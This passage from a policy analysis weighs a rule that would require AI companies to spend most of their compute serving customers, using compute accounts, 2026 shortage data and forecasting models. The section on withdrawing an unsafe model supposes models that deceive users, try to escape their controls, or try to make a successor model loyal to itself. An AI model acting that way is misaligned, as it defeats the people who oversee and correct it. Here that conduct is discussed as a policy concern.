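People would also keep the benefits of existing AI. IFP warns that slower development could delay economic growth and cures for diseases, but sees great value in spreading current capabilities more widely. Mowshowitz thinks almost everyone who signed the letter wants this too, including better chatbots and AI doctors, but wants to avoid a sudden jump to superintelligence.

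*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, proposes letting people keep using existing systems because those are not catastrophically dangerous. If companies did build catastrophically dangerous systems, governments would monitor inference under the same plan, even on small groups of chips. This creates a difficulty for the external-inference minimum, because its supporters want it in force by the time models become dangerous, when serving more customers becomes harder to defend.

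Wider use can help people who want to do harm. According to IFP, current models can design working viral genomes and are much better than human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. A company that has to use 70% of its chips to serve customers may cut its prices, or relax its checks on who is buying and what they ask for. Calero argues, in a discussion of taxes on AI use, that most of the danger of catastrophic misuse comes from more capable models rather than wider use of a given model. This is a fair reply for models already on sale, since a determined attacker can buy access today, but it doesn't address the risk that a company will loosen its safeguards to find customers.

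The objection about jobs is harder to answer, because job losses depend on how much employers use AI as well as on how good it is, and the minimum encourages them to use more. Slower research would help in the long run by delaying models that can replace more workers. Calero also sees some value in the wide use of weaker models, because it gives institutions a chance to find their weak points. But a government worried mainly about unemployment would be unlikely to choose this rule. Gan's model doesn't help answer either objection, because in it the danger of an AI system does not depend on how many customers use it.

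Another paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), suggests taking compute from customers for safety research. It compares this with taking compute from capability research, while limiting how much customers may lose. In this comparison, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without slowing capability research. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. Requiring companies to reserve a large share of compute for customers would rule out taking it from them for safety research. However, capability research becomes the better source for a company that uses more than about 64% of its compute on it. Gan thinks at least one leading company is past that point, because its accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going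 to uses other than serving paying customers.

A duty to serve customers could also speed up AI progress, because the company could spend the extra revenue on more chips for research as well as for customers. Calero points out that money from customers attracts investment, which pays for more research, so a tax on AI use would slow progress indirectly. The duty would not speed up progress in this way if the company had to cut its prices so far that it earned less.

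Supporters also hope the rule would narrow the gap between the models a company uses itself and the models it sells. IFP fears that a company with far better private models could gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* rejects much of an earlier plan from the AI Futures Project but welcomes the plan's aim of limiting this gap.

The external-inference minimum might help a little. The company would have fewer chips for running its private models, and it might have to release its best one to attract enough customers. But it could also use 70% of its chips to serve last year's model and keep the newest for its own staff. The AI Futures Project claims this benefit for the nine-month rule but not for the external-inference minimum.

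### Withdrawing an unsafe model

A company may find out after release that its newest model deceives users or tries to escape its controls. The safe response is to withdraw it, but without that model's customers, the company may fall below its required minimum for serving customers.

Suppose a company must use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers. It has 100 units and uses 70 for customers and 30 for research. It then withdraws a model because of a possible safety problem, and customers want only 50 units of the older one. If the minimum applies to every chip the company has, it is now breaking the law. If the minimum applies only to chips in use, the company can comply by cutting research from 30 units to 21 and leaving about 29 units idle. In both cases the rule penalises the company for being careful, on top of the lost sales. This gives its managers a reason to keep the model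 on sale while they investigate.

A 100% minimum would allow the company to withdraw the model and leave the freed chips idle, but the company could not use them to find out what went wrong or to retrain the model.

The AI Futures Project recognises that a slowdown is not enough in some cases, such as when a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. It says the company should ideally withdraw the model until there is a good remedy, and uses this example to argue for safety cases. Its paper does not exempt a company that withdraws a model from the customer minimum.

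The government could easily suspend the minimum while a model is out of service, provided the company leaves the freed chips idle or uses them to investigate and repair the fault. Without that condition, a company could withdraw a model on a pretext to gain chips for research. Enforcing the condition would make the rule less simple, because auditors would have to decide whether the fault was real and whether the repair was also making the model stronger.

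### Fixed shares compared with limits on risk

A fixed percentage lets officials check compliance without judging how dangerous a model is. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates how a company divides its compute as moderately to highly feasible to measure, because companies probably track it closely already to control their costs. The main difficulty is sorting the uses into categories.

Auditors also need access that a company cannot withdraw. One reader of the AI Futures Project's paper objected that METR, a research group that tests AI models, has employee-level access at Anthropic only because Anthropic allows it. Another replied that bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks, so governments know how to guarantee such access.

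Inspection could also threaten customers' privacy. The AI 2040 plan would give governments physical access to all inference traffic, and the critique of the plan warns that this would let them watch nearly everything people do with AI. Auditors inside a company would need much less access, though they would probably have to look at some customer traffic to make sure it was real.

Because the percentage is also the same for every company, even if it burdens some more than others, a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. A company could still bribe officials to overlook hidden research, but compute records would give investigators concrete evidence to look for.

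The drawback is that a fixed share, unlike a limit on risk, does not reward a company for using safer methods. It can even make those methods impractical. Under the 70% and 25% minimums, a company would have only about 5% of its compute left for capability research, so it could hardly use a safer method that needs ten times the compute.

Monitoring raises the same problem. A careful company would have AI models watch the agents that do its research, and the computing power for this would have to come out of the same 5% unless the monitoring counts as published safety research.

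Like the AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz is most interested in safety cases, and likes the idea of a compute minimum as an addition to them. But Mowshowitz describes the minimum for safety research, not the one for customers.

A limit on risk requires assessors to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Companies will press them for low estimates. A hostile government could press them to call one company dangerous, and nobody could prove that the estimate was biased. Assessors who look only at the coming months may give companies little reason to do long-term safety research. They may also overlook harm outside the company, for instance when a competitor steals a model or trains its own on the model's outputs.

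The two kinds of rule also leave the government uncertain about different things. Gan points out that fixed shares determine when capabilities arrive, provided compute grows as expected, but not how dangerous they will be. A limit on risk fixes the level of danger instead, so the length of the delay is uncertain. Gan sets the limit so that it causes a 12-month delay in the main example. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as in that example, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that fears a foreign competitor might abandon the limit long before then.

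In Gan's ten versions of the model, a limit on risk does anything from raising the chance of catastrophe by 24 points to lowering it by 74. The compute shares lower it in all ten. The limit does badly in some versions because it slows the company late, when its models are most dangerous to operate, and safety research during the delay does not always achieve enough to offset that danger. The AI Futures Project prefers late delay because it expects strong AI to make safety research much more productive. Gan finds that late delay does help if that happens, or if the danger continues after the period ends. These results assume that assessors measure the risk correctly, so the limit might do worse in practice.

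A government could combine the two rules by adapting Calero's idea of looser limits for companies with an approved safety case. A company might ordinarily have to use 70% of its compute for customers, but only 60% once assessors had accepted its case. This would limit the damage bad assessors could do, because they could lower a favoured company's minimum by only 10 percentage points, and any company they unfairly rejected would just have to meet the ordinary minimum.

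## How computing power is divided now, and what customers would gain or lose

How much a 70% minimum would affect a company depends on the share of its compute that already serves customers. The leading companies do not publish that share, so analysts estimate it from stock-market filings, press reports of private accounts and data centres' electricity use. By these estimates, every company with usable figures was well below 70% in 2025 and 2026.

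### What the accounts show

Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on experiments and other research.

Denain and Wu then checked two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The filings omit the cost of final runs, so Denain and Wu converted estimates of the operations needed to train each released model into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Final runs came to 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its training cost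 comes from one video model that might have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Still, the results give some support beyond OpenAI for Calero's assumption that final runs take about a tenth of research compute.

The table shows how companies split their spending between research and customers. Research includes internal use wherever the accounts do not separate it.

| Company and period | Research compute | Serving customers | Customers' share | Basis |
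|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | about 26% | Press reports and estimates |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | about 40% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at most 34% | Prospectus, with an estimate for free users |
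| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | Listing documents |

OpenAI's cloud bill was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The documentation counts $5 billion of the 2024 bill as research and assumes the rest went to serving customers. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates a roughly even split between the two.

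The 2025 figures for Anthropic are Epoch AI's estimates, based on reporting by The Information. Anthropic reportedly kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after the direct costs of earning it. Epoch treats the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as spending on inference, and calls its estimates somewhat speculative.

According to Anthropic's prospectus, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, at most 27% of the total. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving free users cost at most another $640 million.

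A year earlier, paying customers had accounted for up to 44%. Revenue then grew fourteenfold, but spending on serving customers grew about 2.3 times and spending on research grew about five times. About 70% of the extra compute spending went to research and internal use, while customers were complaining about limits.

To meet a 70% minimum in that half-year, Anthropic would have had to spend about $6.3 billion on serving customers, a little over twice what it spent. Spending on research and internal use would have fallen by about 55%, from $5.9 billion to $2.7 billion.

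Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud, using chips that OpenAI does not pay for or control. Epoch thinks Microsoft could use up to 25% as much compute for this as OpenAI has in total. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units and uses half to serve customers, while Microsoft uses another 25 to serve OpenAI's models. Customers then get 50% of OpenAI's own compute, or 60% of the total if Microsoft's share is included. Anthropic does pay for the chips on which Amazon, Google and Microsoft serve Claude, so its accounts include them. A rule based on each company's bills would therefore count this kind of serving for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, even though the business is similar.

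**Google, Meta and xAI.** Nobody outside these companies has a good estimate of how they split compute between research and customers. Epoch has only estimated how many chips each AI lab uses, in Nvidia H100 equivalents based on rated speed. Its middle estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI (xAI's name since it joined SpaceX). DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

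The estimate of OpenAI's computing power is more certain than the estimate of Anthropic's, because OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch uses Nvidia's sales to convert that power into a number of chips, and gets a similar number from OpenAI's cloud bill. The estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's power supply.

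Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows why Google and Meta are hard to assess. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other firms and runs Gemini for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Meta likewise needs many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI has rented a whole data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

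If a regulator counted all of Google's machine-learning compute and treated cloud rental as serving customers, Google's starting share for customers would be about 50%, even if it served no more Gemini users than it does now. If the regulator counted only DeepMind's compute, the starting share could be quite different. The choice would also affect which companies lose most against their rivals.

All the splits in the table are shares of spending. Shares of operations would be different, because some jobs use more of a chip's capacity than others. Pre-training keeps chips busy, while inference often leaves much of their capacity unused, and experiments lose time to failed jobs and waiting. Suppose a company spends 70% of its money on serving and 30% on pre-training, and its chips reach 10% of their rated speed when serving and 25% when training. Serving then accounts for about 48% of the operations.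 Chip-hours, which Dean and Larsen would use, avoid this problem because an hour counts the same however much of the chip's capacity is used.

### Epoch's case for an even split

A company can improve its AI's answers by training the model longer or by using more computing power for each answer once the model is trained. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that companies should therefore devote similar amounts of computing power to training models and running them.

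As a rule of thumb, a company that uses ten times as much compute for training can get the same quality with about a tenth of the compute for inference. Suppose it uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to serve it. If it trains with 10 units instead, it can serve the same customers equally well with 10, so the total falls from 101 units to 20. If the rule holds exactly, no other split provides the same service with less total compute.

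The exchange rate between training and inference need not be one for one. Suppose β tenfold steps of extra training save α tenfold steps of inference. Let T be the compute for training and I the compute for inference. A tiny shift towards training then adds training compute proportional to βT and saves inference compute proportional to αI. These amounts are equal at the split that minimises total compute, so βT = αI, and training's share of the total is α/(α+β). If one step of training saves two steps of inference, a company with 300 units should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. One use would be ten times the other only if the exchange rate were at least ten to one, and Epoch finds no evidence of rates that extreme.

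Epoch's argument holds only if the company can still make such trades. If it has already used every method of reducing the compute needed for inference and demand keeps growing, inference will take most of its compute. Epoch also assumes that the company knows in advance how much customers will use each model, which Anthropic did not in 2026.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how wasteful a 70% minimum would be. If training and inference compute trade off one for one, quality for a fixed number of requests depends on the product of the two. The company with 100 units, using 60 for research and 40 for inference, does as well as one that splits 98 units evenly between them. Moving to 30 and 70 lowers that figure to about 92, a small loss. If the company must also reserve 25 units for published safety research, leaving 5 for training and 70 for inference, the figure falls to about 37.

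But this calculation treats all research compute as training for the model that customers use, when most of it goes to experiments that may improve later models. By OpenAI's figures for 2024, final training runs cost about $500 million and serving cost about $1.8 billion. Epoch's argument compares serving a model with training that same model, so OpenAI's even split between research and customers in 2025 does not confirm it. The calculation also leaves out how much the rule would slow later improvements.

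### The shortage of 2026

In the spring of 2026, AI companies could not meet customer demand. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reported that Anthropic's API had worked 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April. That is about 23 hours of outages, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that software companies typically promise. Retool, a software company, switched its AI agent from Claude to an OpenAI model because of the outages, even though its founder thought Claude was better.

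In late March Anthropic reduced usage allowances on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. It also temporarily doubled allowances at quieter hours, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. GitHub and Windsurf, which sell programming tools, also introduced new limits. OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, partly to free computing power for coding and business products. It scheduled the website and app to close on 26 April and the API to close in September.

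The main cause was agents, which use far more tokens than a chat does. OpenAI's API processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by late March. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a long contract rose 48% in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers for three-year contracts.

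Anthropic could have served more people during the shortage by doing less research, since research and internal use took about two thirds of its compute spending. The external-inference minimum would have required it to do so. But extra chips would not have prevented every outage, since software faults cause some.

Compute was still scarce in the autumn. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, another reprinted Journal article, reported that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year, even though the chip dates from 2022 and ageing chips normally get cheaper. In October, RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still struggling to get enough capacity from the big cloud companies. When demand exceeds its long-term capacity, Anthropic buys short-term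 compute at a higher price. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) found that the company's revised prospectus put this at $5.0 billion for one quarter.

There were also signs of weaker demand. Some start-ups were reselling compute they had bought for customers who never came. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, after growing almost 150% in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown largely on models that people disliked and a strong competing model from OpenAI, and adds that use may also dip in the summer. If this is right, demand for Anthropic's chips depends a lot on how its newest model compares with its competitors' models.

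### What would happen to prices

During the shortage, Anthropic relied heavily on usage limits, and some customers couldn't access the service. A large price rise would have risked losing users to competitors. Extra serving capacity might therefore not lower prices at first. Customers would get higher limits and fewer interruptions, and the company would have to cut prices only after it had met all the demand at existing prices.

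If Anthropic had to roughly double its service, as in the example above, the price cut it needed would depend on how strongly customers respond to prices. The table shows three possible responses, none of them measured. It assumes that no customers are waiting to be served and that each unit of compute provides as much service as before.

| Extra use for each 1% cut in price | Price cut needed | Revenue |
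|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 31% | up about 44% |
| 1% | about 52% | unchanged |
| 0.5% | about 77% | down about 52% |

In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost the company about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so even a 77% price cut would leave enough to cover that cost. Little would remain after it paid its cloud partners and its marketing costs.

If Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion fell by 52%, it would have $7.8 billion, less than the $8.95 billion it spent on compute in those six months. It might then give up some computing power, like the company in the first section that gave up 43 units. Some of its contracts would allow this. From early 2027 it can end its rental from SpaceX on 90 days' notice, which at full delivery would save about $3.1 billion a month. But its contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether it uses the chips or not.

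Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts at least $542 billion of Anthropic's future commitments for compute and infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware gets about $800 billion by adding up the contracts named in the prospectus. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If the company had to pay for chips that it was not allowed to use for research, it would accept almost any price from customers for using them. Customers would benefit, but some of the chips could end up doing work that hardly anyone values.

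The effect on the market would depend on how many companies the rule covered. Suppose that at the end of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised the share of their computing power used to serve customers to 70%, from about 50% and 40%. Together they would have shifted roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents to customers, increasing the computing power they used for serving by about half. That is a large increase for people who use their models, but less than 5% of the AI chips that Epoch estimates were running worldwide.

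### When demand might run out

If demand grew as it did in early 2026, these two companies would soon find customers for that much extra capacity. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in each of the two years to the end of 2025, a pace that adds 50% in under four months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth, if it continued for a year, would be a little over fourfold, so even after the slowdown demand was roughly keeping up with that growth in computing power. Bank of America's analysts expect demand for CoreWeave's chips to exceed supply until at least 2029.

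Demand at a single company is less secure than demand across the industry. Two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's sales, and losing either would suddenly free a lot of computing capacity.

Companies generally serve the most profitable uses first, so each additional chip tends to earn less. OpenAI, for example, closed its video generator, Sora, after judging that the computing power was more valuable in coding and business products. Under a 70% minimum, Sora might be worth reopening, because it would use chips that the company could not give to its researchers. This would have some value for customers, since people enjoyed making the videos.

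After that, a company could give free users larger allowances or sell overnight processing at a very low price. It could also have its models think longer about every question, which can improve answers to hard questions but not to "What is the capital of France?" The extra tokens would still count towards the minimum, because the rule measures the compute used to serve customers, not how much they benefit.

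For the same reason, a company would gain less from making its models run on less compute. Suppose it uses the required minimum of 70 of its 100 units for customers, then finds a way to do the same work with 42. Without the rule, it could move the other 28 units to research, but under the rule it has to sell 67% more work to remain compliant. If customers don't want the extra work, the improvement saves it nothing. A regulator could avoid this by lowering the minimum when a company becomes more efficient, but the company would then get more compute for research, which the rule is meant to prevent.

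Regulators could look for signs that customers already had as much service as they wanted. Prices would fall without much increase in paid use, free service would take a growing share of the chips, and answers might use more tokens on average while users' ratings stayed flat. No single sign would be proof, since prices also fall when serving becomes cheaper. Together, they would be a good reason to let a company leave some chips idle without counting them against the minimum.

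New models also create demand. The agents that caused the shortage depend on models that can carry out long programming tasks, and earlier models were too unreliable for much of this work. If the rule delays better models, customers may eventually run out of new uses for the ones they have.

### What customers lose by waiting

Better models can give customers more than extra chips would. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through lower prices and improved efficiency. A customer with a fixed budget could buy about 67% more work. That is only slightly less than the 75% more serving capacity that the company with 100 units in the first section gained by halving its research. The Opus 5.5 gain came with a single release, and further research may produce more such gains, but a company can move the same computing power from research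 to customers only once.

HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, gives some idea of how quickly general models have improved in medicine. It has 5,000 health conversations, and doctors wrote the criteria for judging the replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%, and o3, released in April 2025, scored 60%. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, beat that version of GPT-4o at about a twenty-fifth of the cost. If o3 had come out a year later, people would have spent another year taking their health questions to a much worse model, and running more copies of GPT-4o would not have made up for that.

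These are OpenAI's own results, and a good score in written conversations does not show that patients recover. The benefit is even less direct in drug development. A better model may suggest a promising molecule sooner, but laboratory work and clinical trials would still take years. Delaying the model by six months would therefore delay the drug by six months at most, and by less if the researchers were waiting for something else, such as trial results.

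Whether customers gain from the rule depends on how the value of extra service now compares with the value they lose by waiting longer for the next model. Suppose today's models are worth 100 a year to customers, and the extra capacity raises that to 120. The value rises by a smaller percentage than the number of chips because customers already had the most valuable uses. Suppose also that the next model would be worth 150 a year, and the rule delays it from month 12 to month 18. Over the 18 months, customers get 175 without the rule and 180 with it. If the next model would be worth 200 a year, they get 200 without the rule and still 180 with it.

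Customers can gain overall at first if the delay is short and the next model is only moderately better, but this is less likely over several generations of models because the delays add up. The numbers are invented and leave out the risk of catastrophe, but they show that the benefits of extra capacity would not always outweigh the losses from delay for customers. Supporters of the rule should therefore not count on customers as allies.

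The gains and losses would also fall on different people. Someone who has to stop work whenever they reach Claude's usage limit would benefit as soon as the company moved chips from training to serving customers. A patient whose illness has no treatment yet would gain little from easier access to today's models, unless researchers used that access to find one.

### Scientific projects

DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, its protein model, was neither a service sold to customers nor an attempt to build a stronger general model. It needed little computing power by today's standards. Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that the final training of AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. In theory, eight H100s can match the speed of those cores. The earlier experiments needed more, but even a hundred times as much would be tiny compared with the 1.58 million H100 equivalents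 that Epoch attributes to DeepMind. DeepMind later ran the system on more than 200 million proteins and released the predictions for free.

Under an external-inference minimum, training such a system would count against the remaining 30%, and the 200 million predictions probably would too. DeepMind ran them itself and published the results, so no customer was using the model, although biologists around the world benefited. If DeepMind had let biologists run AlphaFold on its servers, the same computation might have counted as serving customers. With the safety share also set aside, the project would have to fit into about 5% of the company's compute, alongside all work to improve its commercial models.

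The project is small enough to fit, but a company might not give it the compute. Hindustan Times reports that Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute Google gave to long-term research. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back, told one of his teams that Google had cut their compute in favour of another project. He soon left for OpenAI. If Google's research compute were halved, a project with no prospect of revenue might be among the first to be cut.

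The other proposals would hinder this work less. Dean and Larsen's cap would not apply to a protein model, and IFP's proposal would encourage such projects.

A government could exempt specialised scientific models from the external-inference minimum if the company publishes their results. AlphaFold would be an easy case, but a general model being trained on chemistry would be much harder to judge, because the training might also improve its reasoning in other subjects. A published scientific model could also be dangerous, for instance if it designed viruses. An auditor would have to consider both the wider effects of the training and the model's dangers before approving the exemption.

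## Models of how far the rule would slow AI progress

The rule's safety benefit and its downside for customers both depend on how much it slows research. The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model to estimate the slowdown, but researchers disagree about how strongly progress depends on computing power.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts how quickly AI will take over and speed up AI research. It measures progress in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency (how much a company gets out of each operation). If a company trains with twice as many chips and finds a method that needs half as many operations for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

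Better software comes from research effort. That effort depends on experiment compute, the part of research compute used to test new methods, and on the labour of the people and AI agents who write the code for those tests. It also depends on *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Each improvement takes more effort than the last because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first.

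In the model, labour can replace compute only up to a point. Ten times as much experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, an estimate based on interviews and surveys. A hundred times as much coding labour only about doubles research effort, and no amount of coding labour can multiply it by more than about 15. If a company's chips can run only fifty experiments a day, it gains little from having agents that can program a thousand.

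Automated Coder is the milestone at which AI fully automates software engineering. Up to that point, the forecast mainly extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete. The forecasters have to guess what length would amount to full automation. After that milestone, most of the progress comes from better taste in choosing experiments, which a company can improve even with a fixed number of chips.

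If AI's research taste improved fast enough, research could keep accelerating without more chips, and the rule would slow progress but not stop the acceleration. This did not happen in the median case with Lifland's December 2025 parameters, where each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the one before when only taste improved. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster.

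The group admits that many of its parameter values are guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, trusts the model more for predicting when Automated Coder will arrive than for the period afterwards, which is what the rule is mostly about. The model's structure has also changed a lot. The previous version counted only labour as an input to better software, and adding experiment compute pushed back the forecast for superhuman coding by about a year.

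### The projection for the 70% and 25% minimums

For its August proposal, the AI Futures Project assumed that the government would impose both minimums once companies reached Automated Coder, leaving 5% of compute for capability research. It also assumed that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. The projection is therefore for a company that effectively uses 10% of its compute for capability research, and it applies equally to a 90% customer minimum with no safety share.

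For the company with 100 units of compute, 60 of them in research, the rule would mean a cut to 10 units, or to 5 if none of the safety research helped capabilities. The rule would be much weaker if half of the safety research helped capabilities, because the company would effectively keep 17.5 units.

The group ran the projection once with Kokotajlo's median parameters and once with Lifland's. It published the results as charts and gave no figure for the delay in the text, but it says that most of the delay comes at fairly low levels of capability.

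This happens partly because AI progress speeds up in the model. Suppose AI would normally take 12 months to cover the first half of the range that matters and 3 months to cover the second. A rule that doubles both times adds 12 months to the first half but only 3 to the second. The company also keeps adding chips during those months, so by the second half the rule slows progress by less than a factor of two. Gan's calculation for a similar cut, described earlier, shows the same pattern.

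Compared with the compute minimums, the nine-month rule allows faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. If AI assistants make researchers only 10% faster, losing the newest assistants can have little effect on the speed of research. But if the newest assistants make research ten times as fast, and those from nine months ago make it only three times as fast, the rule cuts the speed of research by 70%.

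The projection for the nine-month rule also needs a clear date on which each model finishes training. One reader of the AI Futures Project's paper objected that this date would be hard to define. If companies update their models every week, a regulator has to decide whether each update restarts the nine months.

The group also compared starting dates for the compute minimums. Starting earlier mostly postpones Automated Coder and adds less time after it. Whether this is better depends on whether the period before or after Automated Coder is more dangerous.

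### A rough size for the slowdown

In simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a company that cuts its research compute to a tenth and then holds it there takes about six times as long to get from one level of capability to another as a company that keeps its research compute fixed at its original level. The 80% range is 3.5 to 8 times.

The standard model multiplies today's software efficiency by all the training compute a company has ever used, as if each new method also improved past training runs. In that model, a company that suddenly lost most of its chips would keep progressing nearly as fast as its researchers found new methods, even though it would have far fewer chips to train models with those methods. The modified version corrects this by applying new methods only to new training.

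A short formula shows where the figure of six comes from. Suppose research compute falls by a factor *k*, research effort falls by a factor *q*, and progress becomes *N* times slower. To reach the same capability with fewer chips, the company needs software that is *k/N* times as efficient. But better software is harder to find, and a parameter *β* describes how quickly the difficulty grows. The slowdown is then

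*N* = *q* × (*k/N*)^*β*, which gives *N* = (*q* × *k*^*β*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

With *k* = 10 and *q* = 2.5, progress slows by a factor of 2.5 if ideas never get harder to find (*β* = 0), and by a factor approaching 10 if they get harder to find very quickly. A *β* of about 1.7 gives a factor of six. With the same *β*, the company that goes from 60 units of research compute to 10 would progress about four times more slowly.

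These figures are probably too high for a real external-inference minimum, because they are based on compute staying fixed after the cut. Under the rule, the company could keep buying chips and use the permitted share for research.

### Whether progress really depends on compute

The models differ most on what happens once AI can do nearly all the work of a researcher. If chips then limit how fast the company can test ideas, a cut in compute still slows progress, however clever the AI is. The cut does much less if a clever enough AI can make progress with few experiments.

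Economists often describe such cases with a formula in which two inputs can partly replace each other:

research speed = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, both human and AI, and each equals 1 today. The further *ρ* is below zero, the less well labour can replace compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies this formula to AI research with Epoch's value for *ρ*, −0.4. At that value, even unlimited labour would make research only about six times faster than today unless compute grows. Economic estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum speed without more compute at about 2 to 100 times today's.

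The rule lowers this maximum in proportion to the cut in compute. Suppose a company has unlimited AI researchers, but its research compute has fallen to a sixth of today's level. With Epoch's value, it would do research at about today's speed. Across the full range of values, its speed would be between about a third of today's and 17 times today's.

Much of the evidence for such estimates comes from manufacturing plants, which AI research may not resemble. *ρ* could also change. Extra labour may replace a lot of compute if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but it can't if useful experiments need models nearly as large as the newest one.

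The table shows how fast the company with 60 units in research would find better software after a cut, as a percentage of its speed before. The percentages are simple calculations based on the assumptions above and Gan's assumption that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute. They leave out the effect of smaller training runs.

| Assumption | Cut from 60 to 30 | Cut from 60 to 10 |
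|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort | 76% | 49% |
| Gan's square root | 71% | 41% |
| *ρ* = −0.4, with today's labour | 69% | 35% |
| *ρ* = −0.4, with unlimited AI labour | 50% | 17% |

The first three rows give fairly similar results for the smaller cut. In the last row, chips are the only limit on research, so research slows in proportion to the cut. The rule would therefore slow a company's research by a larger percentage after automation than before, though that research might still be faster than today's.

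Human researchers would still have ideas, and the rule doesn't limit how many researchers a company employs. The company could also pay experts to write better training data. Lifland expects companies with a huge supply of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments, a shift the AI Futures Model leaves out. A company that lost most of its research chips would have even more reason to make this shift.

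Methods that make training more efficient could also make up for some of the lost chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* measures these methods by how much extra compute a company would need to get the same result without them. It quotes Amodei as saying that the leading companies often find improvements worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes ones worth 2 times, and occasionally ones worth 10 times. Ten of the 1.2-times improvements, if their effects multiply, are worth about six times the compute, which would offset cutting a training run to a sixth of its size. However, the company would probably have found many of them without the rule, and could have used them with all its chips.

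*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pre-training used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the operations and hardware used to develop each. Among those that needed significant resources, the amounts required doubled every year. Barnett doubts that caps on compute would be enough on their own to slow progress. The catalogue covers only pre-training, so it offers little evidence about reinforcement learning, where each experiment also needs many rollouts.

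*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match GPT-2 on one basic measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Companies' computing power also grew quickly in those years, so this doesn't show that ideas alone can sustain progress. The paper notes that better algorithms have historically depended on that growth. It also cites a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues on how a shortage of training compute could hold back capabilities.

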